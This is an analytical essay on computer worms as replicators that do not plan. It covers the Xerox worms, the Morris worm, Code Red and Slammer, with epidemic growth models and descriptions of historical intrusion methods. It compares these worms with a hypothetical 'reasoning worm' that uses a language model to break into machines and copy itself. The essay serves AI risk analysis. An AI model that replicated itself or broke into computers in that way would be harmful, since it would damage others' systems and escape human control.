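# Computer worms as dangerous replicators that do not plan

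## What a worm is and what it means to say that it does not plan

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network without a person's help. Researchers at Xerox built experimental worms around 1980. The first worm to cause a large outbreak was the Morris worm, which spread across the Internet in November 1988. Later examples include Slammer in 2003 and WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. All of them followed instructions their programmers had fixed in advance.

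The damage these worms did was out of proportion to their size. Slammer was 376 bytes long, about as much data as sixty words of English. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected at least 75,000 machines, and that cancelled flights and cash-machine failures followed. WannaCry's worm file was about 3.7 megabytes (Panda Security, 2017). The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, although the health service was not its specific target. In five areas, emergency departments had to send patients elsewhere. A month later, NotPetya paralysed the container shipping line Maersk.

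Worms have done great harm without pursuing goals in any rich sense or working out how to reach them. Much of the concern about advanced AI is about systems that do both. To judge how much follows from this difference, we need to know exactly what a worm does and have a definition of planning precise enough to apply to it.

### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw or weak setting that lets an outsider make a computer do something it should not. An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a software update that removes one. The Slammer worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, SQL Server, that the security researcher David Litchfield discovered in July 2002. The flaw was a buffer overflow, in which a message longer than the program allowed for would spill into neighbouring memory, and the computer could run any instructions in the excess. Microsoft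 released a patch before the flaw became public. After someone released the worm on 25 January 2003, Moore and colleagues recorded 74,856 infected addresses within thirty minutes, all belonging to machines that lacked the patch, which had been available for months.

The payload is the part of a worm that does something other than spread. In WannaCry it was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key. SecureWorks' *WCry Ransomware Analysis* describes the ransomware as a separate program that the worm carried and started after arrival. Slammer had no payload. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that a missing or broken payload was by far the most common case among worms up to 2003. It points out that a worm can still spread if its payload has a bug, but usually not if its spreading code does.

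People often call worms viruses. Spafford drew the classic distinction in *The Internet Worm Program* (1988), when the press was calling the Morris worm a virus. A worm runs by itself and sends a complete working copy of itself to other machines, whereas a virus is code that adds itself to another program and runs only when that program does, much as a biological virus needs a cell. *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013), from the US standards agency NIST, adds that a worm usually runs without any action by a user, but warns that most malicious software by then mixed the old categories. Specialists have never quite agreed on where to draw the line. Peter Szor's textbook chapter *Strategies of Computer Worms* (2005) treats worms as a subclass of viruses, and its list of well-known worms includes programs such as Melissa (1999)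 that ran only when somebody opened an infected document. The strict sense of "worm", in which nobody at the receiving end has to do anything, is the useful one for questions about autonomy.

A broader word covers worms and viruses alike. A replicator is anything that brings about copies of itself, whether or not it has goals.

### The cycle of infection

An outbreak is one short cycle, repeated on every machine the worm reaches. The program finds the address of another computer, gets in through a vulnerability and copies itself there. Once the copy runs, it does the same. Weaver and colleagues sort worms by how they carry out each step. To find targets, a worm can scan (probe addresses in sequence or at random), use a list that its author prepared, read addresses stored on the infected machine, or wait for other computers to make contact. The fastest worms are those whose exploit runs the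 new copy at once. With other worms, the copy sits on the disk until somebody logs in or restarts the machine.

Slammer compressed the cycle into a single message. Weaver, Staniford and colleagues, in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, set out the whole program as a short list of operations. The overflow gave the worm control of the machine. The worm located the Windows functions it needed, took a starting number from the time since the machine had last booted, and entered a loop with two steps: generate the next number, and send the packet to the Internet address with that number. Each number came from the one before by a rule of the form

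x′ = (a·x + b) mod 2³²

where x is the last number, a and b are constants, and the result is a whole number between 0 and about 4.3 billion. The program did not wait for replies and kept no record of where it had sent packets. If a packet reached a machine with an unpatched copy of SQL Server, that one packet was the search, the break-in and the copy together.

WannaCry's loop had more branches. SecureWorks found two parallel processes, one that went through the local network's addresses in order and one that picked random addresses on the Internet. For each local address, the worm tried to connect to port 445, the numbered channel that Windows uses for file sharing. If the connection succeeded, the worm launched an exploit, and it dropped the attempt after ten minutes, according to Malwarebytes' *The worm that spreads WanaCrypt0r*. The worm also checked whether the target already had a backdoor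 named DoublePulsar. If it did, the worm could enter that way; if not, it used an exploit named EternalBlue.

A worm's propagation logic is its set of rules for finding and entering new machines. The programmers who wrote Slammer and WannaCry set these rules before release, and nothing the worms encountered afterwards changed them.

### Agentic planning

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives a suitable definition of agentic planning in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). A system engages in agentic planning when it makes and carries out plans to reach its objectives, relying on models of the world. It has a model that represents which actions cause which outcomes, and it uses the model to select actions whose outcomes rate highly by some set of criteria. A clear example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The system doesn't need a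 particular algorithm, but it must fit this description closely enough that an observer can predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner.

By this standard, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo is a planner, and so are various self-driving cars, as far as Carlsmith understands them. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling down hills are not, even though forest fires bring about the same kind of outcome fairly reliably, which would satisfy many looser definitions of agency. Some systems are hard to classify. Carlsmith left open whether AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft with long and flexible strategies, represented the distant consequences of its moves. The emphasis on planning also guards against loose language, since people readily say that a thermostat is "trying" to keep a house at a certain temperature, but few would say that it plans to.

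A worm's scanning loop, like a thermostat, ties an action to a condition. Its core rule has the form "if this port answers, send these bytes". The program does not represent what the bytes will do to the other machine, and it has no criterion for ranking one result above another. It sends the same bytes whether the address belongs to a hospital or to a researcher recording the attack.

It would be too quick, though, to say that a worm does not plan because it consists of if-then rules. Carlsmith compares such a rule to the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot stove, but also observes that all complex cognition is ultimately a large number of simple steps, so the presence of if-thens settles nothing. A better test is to ask what happens when the consequences of an action change and its trigger does not. A planner's behaviour should change, provided its model covers the difference. A worm's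 will not. Slammer had infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. From then on its scanning gained it very little and made it conspicuous, and within an hour many sites were filtering its traffic. The surviving copies kept scanning regardless. Moore and colleagues remark that a more sophisticated worm might have stopped at that point and lain dormant on more than 75,000 machines. (One extra fixed rule could have produced such a pause, so a single well-timed act would not prove planning either.)

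Errors in Slammer's random number generator are further evidence that the worm did not plan. Its author got one constant wrong and failed to clear a storage slot in the processor, so each copy cycled through only part of the Internet's address range. Many copies could never reach their own local network, and no copy could detect or correct for this. The outbreak succeeded anyway because different copies started from different numbers and together covered the range.

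Someone planned every worm. The author had an objective and a model of how certain computers respond, and chose the instructions accordingly. But Carlsmith's definition requires a system to make plans as well as execute them, and a fixed worm only executes them. It appears to have foresight only in situations its author thought of.

The borderline case is a worm that tries several methods in a set order. WannaCry, which checked for a backdoor before using its exploit, is a small example, and the Morris worm is a larger one. Seeley, in *A Tour of the Worm*, reconstructed the Morris worm's main loop from the decompiled program. The worm had three ways into a machine: a bug in a service that gave out information about users, a debugging feature in mail software, and guessed passwords. It targeted gateways between networks first, then machines named in the host's system files, then random addresses.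 It kept a table of the machines it had found and marked those it had infected. After twelve hours it reset the table and started over.

This behaviour is closer to planning than a thermostat's. The table is a crude record of the worm's surroundings, and an observer who assumed that the program was trying to infect as many machines as possible would predict a fair amount of what it did. But the author chose the order of preference. Seeley explains that one file came early because the machines listed in it were likely to accept connections without a password, a judgement about consequences that a person made before release. The program could not revise the order after failures or work out a fourth way in. Like Slammer, it does not plan, but it comes closer to planning than Slammer does, which fits Carlsmith's view that similarity to human planning comes on a spectrum.

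### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Worms look purposeful partly because discussions of self-copying software often conflate autonomy, replication, adaptation and planning. Each can occur without some of the others.

A program is autonomous to the degree that it runs without a person. Slammer was more autonomous than Melissa, because Melissa needed someone to open a document and Slammer needed no one after its release. A program replicates if it causes copies of itself to be made. AlphaGo and self-driving cars do not replicate, but on Carlsmith's account AlphaGo and at least some of the cars do plan.

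Adaptation is a change in a replicator's behaviour that helps it keep spreading. The change can come from the replicator's operators. *Strategies of Computer Worms* describes worms with an update interface, through which an attacker can send new code to machines the worm already controls. Such an attacker could use one exploit for the first 24 hours of an outbreak and then introduce a set of others. The change can also come from evolution, as when an influenza virus mutates and selection favours the variants that escape immunity, or from the replicator's own reasoning. These cases can look alike from outside, because in each one the replicator meets an obstacle and later gets past it. But the replicator itself plans only when it reasons its way to the change. A defender would also have to interrupt each process at a different point, since cutting an attacker off from the update interface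 does nothing to stop mutation.

The table compares four cases on all four properties. A reasoning worm uses a language model to work out how to enter each new machine. The human intruder breaks into computers by hand and counts as adapting only in a loose sense, because there are no copies to inherit the change.

| | Autonomy | Replication | Adaptation | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed worm, such as Slammer | Yes | Yes | None of its own; operators may release a new version | No |
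| Biological virus | Yes | Yes, inside a host's cells | Yes, by evolution | No |
| Human intruder | No, a person does the work | No | Yes, by reasoning | Yes |
| Reasoning worm | Yes | Yes | Yes, by its own reasoning | Yes, at least about how to enter the next machine |

The fixed worm and the biological virus differ in only one column. Carlsmith, who argues that power-seeking planners are the greater danger, also groups computer viruses with pathogens, as things optimized for copying themselves that lack the relevant kind of agency. Unlike the fixed worm, a human intruder can find a way around an unfamiliar defence but has to spend time and attention on each new machine.

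The two remaining questions are how much danger autonomy and replication bring by themselves, and what planning would add. Fixed worms are good evidence on the first, because they have both of these properties and neither of the other two, apart from what their operators supply. The older history of worms is only indirect evidence on the second, because humans did the planning for those worms, most of it before the outbreaks began.

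## The Morris worm of 1988 and the experiments before it

### Creeper and the Xerox worms

The first programs to move through a network by themselves had the permission of everyone involved. In 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at the research company BBN, wrote Creeper to demonstrate software that let a running program transfer itself to another computer, such as one with less work to do. On each machine Creeper printed a message that ended "catch me if you can". Drawing on better sources than the popular histories that often call Creeper the first computer virus, Kopriva's *50 years of malware?* (2021) found that Thomas's version removed itself from each machine as it left, so there was only ever one copy. Thomas's colleague Ray Tomlinson later made a version that replicated, and wrote Reaper to find and terminate the copies. In OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* (2014),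 Tomlinson recalled that Creeper could have visited at most 28 machines and that it caused no problems on any of them.

John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, which had over 100 Alto computers on a local network, many of them idle at night. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes programs that spread over idle machines to share out a large computation. Each machine ran one part of the worm, called a segment. When a worm needed another machine, a segment queried one address after another until an idle computer answered, then sent it a request to restart and load a copy of the program. The worm could not take over a machine that another program was using, and Shoch and Hupp left out the code needed to write to a disk.

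The segments sent one another regular status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others treated it as lost and started a replacement. This rule kept the worm running when a computer failed, but it could also make the worm grow. Suppose a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable, and somebody briefly disconnects the repeater in the middle. Each segment loses contact with the other and starts a replacement, so there are two worms when the connection returns.

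One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running as a test, and in the morning they found dozens of machines had crashed. If anyone restarted one, the worm soon loaded itself, crashed the machine again and went on looking for others. Some of the computers were behind locked doors. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had picked up an error on its way between machines and could no longer start properly anywhere, though they never established this. They had worried about this kind of problem and built in an emergency stop, a special packet that made every running worm shut down. The packet stopped the worm, but about 100 machines around the building were still crashed. They later added a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could restrict or shut down any worm that grew past a set limit.

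No one had programmed the worm to crash computers. Shoch and Hupp guessed that the crashes came from a damaged copy of the worm combined with its rule for replacing lost segments. They were able to stop the worm because they had kept a way to intervene.

### How the Morris worm spread

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released his worm on the evening of Wednesday 2 November 1988. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) reports an analysis of Cornell's mail logs, which found tests of one of the attacks from 19 October onwards, a launch or final test at 5:02 p.m. on 2 November, and the infection of a second Cornell machine two minutes later. Others thought that Morris started the outbreak by logging in remotely to a computer at MIT. By about nine o'clock the worm had reached Stanford, on the other side of the country.

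The Morris worm entered computers without permission. It first looked for other computers to infect, and it got most of their addresses from records on the machine it had already infected. It ran a standard utility that listed nearby gateways, and it read the files where administrators and users named machines they trusted and where users gave forwarding addresses for their mail. Orman (2003), in *The Morris Worm*, regards this as one of the cleverest parts of the design. For example, a machine named in a forwarding file almost certainly accepted mail, so it was a candidate for the attack on mail software.

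For each target, the worm tried a trusted login, then the finger service, then mail, and stopped at the first success. Each method was meant to start a command interpreter on the target machine, which is a program that carries out typed commands.

The trusted login did not require a bug. Berkeley Unix, the operating system on many university computers, let people list other machines from which they could run commands without a password. Such trust was often mutual, so the machines a computer trusted were also likely to trust that computer. The worm requested a remote command interpreter under whatever account it was running in, and some machines granted the request.

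Finger was a small service that gave out information about a computer's users. It read each incoming request into a space of 512 bytes without checking the length. The worm sent 536 bytes, mostly machine code for starting a command interpreter. The extra 24 bytes overwrote the stored address where the program would continue, so when the service finished with the request, it jumped into the worm's code. This was a buffer overflow, the same type of flaw that Slammer exploited fifteen years later.

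The mail attack used a debugging feature in sendmail, the program that handled mail on most Berkeley Unix systems. With debugging on, a sender could address a message to a set of commands instead of a person. Programmers found this useful for testing, and Sun Microsystems shipped its version of sendmail with the feature available. Seeley counts nearly 150 sendmail attacks on one site at Utah in a single day.

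The worm also guessed passwords to get into more machines. Unix stored each password in scrambled form, in a file that every user could read. Nobody knew how to reverse the scrambling, but a program could scramble a guess and see whether the result matched. For each account, the worm tried an empty password, the account name, the name doubled, the name reversed, and the user's first and last names. It then tried a built-in list of 432 words, followed by the computer's own online dictionary. Its scrambling routine ran about nine times as fast as the standard one. Spafford, who considered the rest of the code mediocre, concluded that somebody else had probably written this part. Seeley estimated that the built-in list still took at least nine hours to try and a typical dictionary about four weeks, so the obvious guesses mattered most in a short outbreak. Spafford writes in *The Internet Worm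 Incident* that some sites reported that the worm's approach quickly broke more than half of their passwords. Once it had a password, the worm searched that user's files for other machines where the user had an account and tried the same password there.

Whichever route succeeded, the rest of the infection was nearly the same:

1. The worm sent a 99-line program as source code, and the target machine compiled it.
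2. The small program connected back to the infecting machine and fetched three files: its own source code and two ready-made versions of the main worm.
3. The infecting worm tried to build and start each version in turn. If one ran, it deleted its files from the disk, disguised itself as an ordinary command interpreter and began looking for new targets.

One of the ready-made versions was for Sun 3 workstations and the other was for VAX computers running Berkeley Unix, so the worm infected only those machines. Another make of computer might accept and compile the small program, but neither version of the worm would run there. The finger attack worked only on the VAX, because Morris had not written machine code for the Sun. On a Sun, it only crashed the finger service. Spafford estimated that a working Sun version of the attack would have taken only hours to write.

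### The reinfection rule

Morris had allowed for several copies reaching the same machine. After a first attempt to infect other computers, each new copy tried to connect to a particular port on its own machine, where an older copy would normally be listening. If the connection succeeded, the two copies exchanged random numbers, in effect tossing a coin to decide which of them would quit. But each new copy had a one-in-seven chance of skipping this check. A copy that skipped it never took part in a coin toss, and ran until somebody killed it or restarted the computer.

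The exception was meant to stop administrators from keeping the worm out with a harmless program that listened on the same port and posed as an older copy. Spafford guessed this from the code, and the federal appeals court that reviewed Morris's conviction in 1991 gave essentially the same explanation. The court added that Morris had expected ordinary restarts, which happened every week or two, to clear away accumulated copies. He had underestimated how often a machine would be reinfected.

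Much depended on that estimate. Suppose that one new copy reaches an infected machine each day. One in seven keeps running until the machine restarts, so a machine that restarts weekly gathers on average one extra copy between restarts. Probably nobody would notice. Now suppose that a copy arrives every two minutes, so that about four extra copies accumulate each hour. The worm did reach this pace in places. A computer in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 attempts through the finger service in seven and a half hours, though these were attempts and not successful infections, so the example borrows only their rate.

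Copies that lost the coin toss added to the total, because they did not stop at once. A losing copy first had to try more than ten words from its list against the machine's passwords. Seeley calculated that this took over 15 minutes, during which the copy would attack at least eight other machines. If *r* copies arrive each hour, a share *p* of them skip the check, and a loser lingers for *D* hours, the number of copies after *t* hours is roughly

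N(t) ≈ 1 + r(1 − p)D + rpt

The 1 counts the copy that keeps listening, the second term counts the losers still finishing their work, and the third counts the permanent copies. The table gives the result for 30 arrivals an hour and losers that keep running for 15 minutes.

| Share of copies that skip the check | After 1 hour | After 7.5 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 7 (as released) | 12 | 40 | 110 |
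| 1 in 100 | 9 | 11 | 16 |
| None | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Only the third term keeps growing, at a rate set by *p*. With the same attacks, the worm would have been much less conspicuous if Morris had written 100 instead of 7. Even with no exceptions, though, several copies would have been running at any time on a machine hit this often, because the losing copies were slow to exit.

Real machines filled up faster than the formula predicts. The worm infected the University of Utah's central computer science machine at 8:49 p.m. Pacific time, the time zone Seeley's chronology uses for every site. Within 77 minutes the machine had reached its limit of 100 active processes and was unusable, whereas the formula predicts about 13 copies by then. Some of those processes may have been compilers working on new infections, but they probably do not account for the whole gap. An administrator killed the worms at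 10:20, but by 10:40 reinfection had pushed the load higher than before.

Flaws in the check explain part of the difference. Eichin and Rochlis point out that if several copies reached a clean machine within 5 to 20 seconds of each other, none would find an older copy to challenge. All would then try to become the listener, and those that failed would escape every later check. On a slow machine the exchange of numbers could also time out, with the same result, so an overloaded computer produced more permanent copies and became more overloaded. A new copy also did not inherit its parent's list of infected machines and would promptly attack the parent's computer. Spafford called the one-in-seven rule the likely primary cause of the overloading. That seems fair, though the other flaws contributed too. The rule guaranteed that copies would accumulate, and the other flaws made it happen within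 an hour or two.

The worm had no payload. It deleted no files except its own, and although it guessed passwords, it did not send them to anyone. The harm came from the copies, which took up processor time and filled the tables a computer uses to track running programs. Some machines crashed. Administrators shut down gateways between networks to contain the worm, which delayed email for up to several days, and Seeley reports that managers at one institution were frightened enough to wipe every disk that had been online.

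### How many machines, and at what cost

The Morris worm is usually said to have infected 6,000 machines, or 10 percent of the Internet. A recent Tom's Hardware article, *On this day in 1988 the Morris worm slithered out*, still gives that figure. However, nobody counted the machines, and the figure is the product of two others. One of these, the size of the network, is reasonably solid. Spafford notes in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that Mark Lottor told a meeting of Internet engineers in October 1988 that the network had approximately 60,000 computers.

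The estimate that the worm infected 10 percent of the Internet is weak. The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, traced it to MIT in a 1989 report. People there had estimated that the worm infected a tenth of MIT's machines, and others then applied this share to the entire Internet. But sites differed greatly in how many vulnerable VAX and Sun computers they had. At the University of Pennsylvania, the worm made 210 attempts in twelve hours and found no susceptible machine. At one centre of the research institute SRI, staff shut down more than 120 computers and found between a third and a half of them infected.

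Other estimates are mostly lower. The General Accounting Office cited a Harvard researcher's estimate of 1,000 to 3,000, based on questioning users over the network. Spafford wrote soon afterward that the worm had affected less than 5 percent of machines, which would be under 3,000, but in 2003 he gave a range of 3,000 to 6,000. Orman's figure is at least one computer in 20. The evidence supports a number in the thousands, and 6,000 is better read as an upper estimate than as a count.

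The costs are also uncertain. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* gives a range of $200 to $53,000 per site for the cleanup, taken from court documents. A site might have had one infected machine or hundreds, so this range can't sensibly be turned into a total. Accounts of how long the disruption lasted vary too. Metzger (1998), replying on the Bugtraq security mailing list to a claim that the Internet had been useless for days, recalled that the research company Bellcore shut down most of its network in the morning and was mostly back by that evening. But Spafford knew of sites that were still disconnected after three weeks because they doubted the security of their systems.

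### How it was stopped and what followed

Morris's worm had nothing like the stop packet at Xerox, so people had to defend or clean each site separately. Programmers at Berkeley and MIT captured copies during the first night. By about 6 a.m. Eastern time on Thursday, Keith Bostic of Berkeley had sent out a patch for sendmail and advised administrators to rename their compilers, since the worm could not build itself without one. That afternoon, staff at Purdue found that the worm could still reinfect patched machines through the finger service.

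In the evening they confirmed that anyone could defend a machine in seconds by creating a directory named "sh" in the folder where the worm assembled itself. The worm's installation commands deleted any existing file called "sh" and, if one remained, switched to a different name. A directory is not an ordinary file, so the commands neither removed it nor chose another name, and the final step failed. A human intruder would have seen the error and picked a new name, but the worm failed in the same way on every machine with such a directory.

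Many sites made things worse by turning off their mail to keep the worm out. It could still reach them by other routes, and they had cut themselves off from news of the fixes. At 3:34 a.m. on Thursday Andy Sudduth, a friend of Morris at Harvard, posted an anonymous warning with three steps that would have stopped the worm, but it was delayed for about 20 hours at a mail relay that was out of service. By Friday evening both universities had decompiled the program and Bostic had released a final set of patches. Most machines were back on the network by Tuesday 8 November, though monitors recorded infection attempts from stray copies until early December.

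About 50 people met that Tuesday at the National Computer Security Center, a US government body, to review the incident. They credited the quick end to the worm almost entirely to informal contacts among Unix experts, and they recommended a permanent crisis centre. A meeting record in the National Security Archive refers to a "quick response team". The idea became more urgent on 29 November, when an intruder broke into a military network and officials spent two days confused about how to respond. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, then set up the Computer Emergency Response Team, later the CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to such emergencies.

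A federal jury convicted Morris in January 1990 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Morris argued on appeal that prosecutors should have had to prove that he intended to cause a loss, but the appeals court ruled that it was enough that he had intended to enter the computers without authorization.

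Analysts disagreed on that question at first. Spafford found no code that would deliberately harm a system, but he also found none that would stop the spread, and he thought an accidental release was unlikely. He warned that nobody could infer a motive from a program, and mentioned that Cornell's inquiry had found comments in Morris's code that suggested "more sinister possibilities". Seeley saw ample evidence that Morris had designed the worm to spread fast and resist removal.

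Neither observation shows that he wanted to overload the machines, and the worm's design is strong evidence that he did not. To escape notice, the worm changed its process number every few minutes, erased its files and used the name of a common program. But administrators found it because the overload had slowed their computers to a crawl, and Eichin and Rochlis therefore treat reinfection as the flaw that defeated it. Morris probably planned the break-ins in detail but not the damage. He misjudged the rate of reinfection, and the program could not detect or correct the mistake.

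## Worms that outran human response, 2001 to 2004

People needed about a day to find working defences against the Morris worm, but the worms of the early 2000s left them much less time. Code Red infected about 359,000 machines in under 14 hours in July 2001. In January 2003, Slammer reached most of the machines it could infect within ten minutes, and in March 2004 Witty did so in about 45 minutes.

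All three worms picked their targets at random. The Morris worm had relied mainly on addresses stored on infected machines. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) point out in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* that it had to, because so few addresses were in use. With about 60,000 computers on the network, a random guess would have found one about once in 70,000 tries. By July 2001, about one address in 12,000 belonged to a machine that Code Red could infect, and an infected machine could try 12,000 addresses in under 20 minutes.

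### How a random-scanning worm grows

Suppose that N machines on the Internet are vulnerable and that each infected machine scans s addresses per second. There are 2³² possible addresses, so a single scan reaches a vulnerable machine with probability N/2³². At the start of an outbreak, each infected machine therefore infects others at the rate

K = sN/2³²

per second. Later on, some of the machines it finds already have the worm. If a is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, only a fraction 1 − a of the finds are new. There are aN infected machines, so in a short time dt they add

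N da = aN · K(1 − a) dt

new infections. Dividing by N dt gives the growth equation:

da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

Its solution is an S-shaped curve, which epidemiologists had long used for infectious diseases:

a(t) = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

Here T is the time at which the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. Well before T, the outbreak grows exponentially, with a doubling time of ln 2/K, or about 0.69/K. After T, growth slows because most of the vulnerable machines the worm scans are already infected.

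An outbreak that begins on one machine takes about ln(N)/K to infect half of the N vulnerable machines, and only about 2.2/K more to reach 90 percent. For most of that time, therefore, it is so small that few people would notice it. Once one in a thousand vulnerable machines is infected, half will be infected ten doubling times later.

The equation assumes that every copy scans at the same speed, that no firewalls block it and that nobody repairs any machines. It also describes only the average outbreak. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated 100 outbreaks of a worm like Code Red. After four hours the worm had infected 55 percent of vulnerable machines on average, but more than about 80 percent in the worst five runs, because in those runs it happened to find a few more vulnerable machines in the first minutes.

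Patching and cleanup change the equation in different ways. Patching a machine before the worm arrives reduces N, and K falls in proportion. Cleanup removes copies that are already running. If people clean a fraction c of the infected machines per unit of time, the equation becomes

da/dt = Ka(1 − a) − ca

When a is small, this is approximately (K − c)a, so the outbreak grows if K is larger than c and dies out if K is smaller. A copy survives for 1/c on average and takes an average of 1/K to infect another machine, so the worm dies out if its copies usually disappear before they reproduce. If K is larger than c and cleaned machines stay vulnerable, the infected share settles at 1 − c/K. If people also patch the machines they clean, the outbreak eventually runs out of targets, but K must still be larger than c for it to grow at the start.

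Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM analysed a threshold of this kind for computer viruses in 1991. Their later paper, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), reports that only a small fraction of known viruses had turned up in real incidents, partly because many were below the threshold. This meant that modest defences could keep most viruses rare. But those viruses depended on people exchanging software to spread. Moore and colleagues argue that this conclusion does not carry over to worms, which spread many orders of magnitude faster while people clean machines at roughly the same pace as before.

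### Code Red

On 18 June 2001 the security company eEye published details of a buffer overflow in IIS, Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of the Code Red worm appeared on about 12 July, and two eEye analysts stayed up all night studying it. They named it after the soft drink that kept them awake and the phrase "Hacked by Chinese", which the worm put on some web pages. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, found no evidence for or against Chinese hackers being involved.

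The measurements came from CAIDA, an Internet research group at the University of California, San Diego. CAIDA monitored a network telescope, which is a block of addresses with almost no computers on it. The block made up 1/256 of the Internet's address range. Legitimate users have little reason to send anything there, but a worm that scans at random will send it about one packet in 256.

The first version of Code Red spread poorly because of a mistake in its random number generator. The generator's starting number, or seed, determines the sequence it produces. Code Red ran 100 scanning processes on each machine, and each process used a fixed seed that was the same on every machine. (Staniford and colleagues count 99 scanners and one process that defaced web pages.) Every copy therefore worked through the same lists of addresses in the same order, and a new copy began with machines that older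 copies had already tried. Adding copies did not widen the search, so the worm grew linearly instead of exponentially.

The mistake also made the worm easy to track. All copies tried the same 23 addresses in CAIDA's block early in their lists, and each newly infected machine reached all of them within fifteen minutes. The first three machines to probe those addresses were not on any of the worm's lists. Moore and colleagues infer that whoever released the worm had broken into these three separately to start the outbreak.

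Somebody corrected the seed, and a second version began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. The code changed little, but copies now searched different parts of the Internet. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, counted 359,104 infected addresses, with more than 2,000 new ones a minute at the peak. Code Red did little lasting damage to the machines it infected, but its probes crashed or restarted some printers, routers and other devices with web interfaces. Restarting an infected computer removed the worm from memory but left the vulnerability, and many machines were reinfected while their owners installed the patch.

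Code Red was programmed to spread from the 1st to the 19th of each month, flood the White House website with traffic from the 20th to the 28th, and then lie dormant. It stopped spreading at midnight UTC on 19 July, when most of the vulnerable machines were already infected.

The attack on the White House failed because the worm's author gave it the site's numerical address instead of its name. Olavsrud (2001), in *Code Red Worm Squirms Quietly*, reported that officials, who had advance warning, moved the site to a new address. The worm also checked for an active web server at the old address before attacking, which made the attack even easier to prevent. A human attacker could have looked up the new address in seconds, but Code Red had no instruction to do this, so none of its several hundred thousand copies could.

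The growth equation fits the outbreak fairly well. Staniford and colleagues fitted K = 1.8 per hour to scans recorded at one site, and Moore, Shannon and Brown used 1.6 per hour for the CAIDA data. Calculating K directly, from an average of about 11 probes per second per infected machine and 359,000 vulnerable machines, gives a higher value of 3.3 per hour. One likely reason is that many of these machines were not online all day. In CAIDA's August data, infections rose at about 8 a.m. local time and fell in the evening, as people switched their office computers on and off. Many of those people probably did not know that their computer was running a web server.

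The worm survived on computers with wrong clocks until 1 August, when its rules allowed it to spread again. This time K was about 0.7 per hour. Since the code had not changed, Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed somewhat more than half of the vulnerable machines since the first outbreak. But every day from 24 July, CAIDA tested 10,000 of the machines infected in that outbreak, and it found that only 32 percent were patched before the second outbreak, despite heavy news coverage. The share rose to 64 percent only after the second outbreak. The survey is better evidence on patching, because taking machines offline or blocking their traffic would also have reduced K.

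Two more outbreaks followed that year. Code Red II, released on 4 August, exploited the same vulnerability but had unrelated code. It aimed seven of every eight probes at addresses near the infected machine, where other vulnerable computers were more likely to be, and it installed a backdoor. Nimda appeared on 18 September and spread by about five methods, including email and the backdoors left by Code Red II. At one laboratory in Berkeley, its probes rose from almost none to nearly 100 per second in half an hour. Both worms had better search methods than Code Red, but Slammer, the next worm to set a speed record, again used plain random scanning.

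### Slammer

In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated that the number of machines infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, plus or minus one second. They put Code Red's doubling time at 37 minutes, although the growth rates fitted to its first outbreak imply about 25 minutes. By either figure, Slammer's infections doubled more than 150 times as fast.

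The main reason was that Slammer sent its exploit without waiting for a reply. Code Red had to open a connection first, so it sent a request to an address and waited for an answer. Most addresses had no web server to answer, so its scanning processes spent most of their time idle. Slammer fit in a single packet of a type that needs no connection. Including addressing information, it was 404 bytes, compared with about 4,000 for Code Red. An infected machine could send these packets as fast as its network connection would carry them. The fastest machine that Moore and colleagues observed sent 26,000 packets per second, and the average early in the outbreak was about 4,000.

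The growth equation offers a way to check that average. From the doubling time,

K = ln 2 / 8.5 ≈ 0.082 per second, or 4.9 per minute

and with N = 75,000 the scan rate should be

s = K · 2³² / N ≈ 4,700 scans per second

This is close to the measured 4,000. The uncertainty in the doubling time alone allows anything from about 4,200 to 5,300, and the rest of the gap may come from N. Moore and colleagues describe 75,000 as a minimum, because flaws in the worm's random number generator hid some infected machines from their monitors. A population of about 88,000 would give exactly 4,000 scans per second, and Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, later put Slammer's total at 75,000 to 100,000. (The 2003 report gives K as 7 per minute. That is roughly the number of doublings in a minute, and it does not fit the equation.)

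Slammer's own traffic soon slowed its spread. After about three minutes, its copies were together sending 55 million scans per second. At the early average scan rate per copy, 14,000 copies would have been enough to produce this traffic, so later copies were mostly competing with earlier ones for network capacity. The equation predicts that, without congestion, a single copy would have led to 90 percent infection in under three minutes. The monitoring data were only enough to establish that the worm passed 90 percent within ten minutes.

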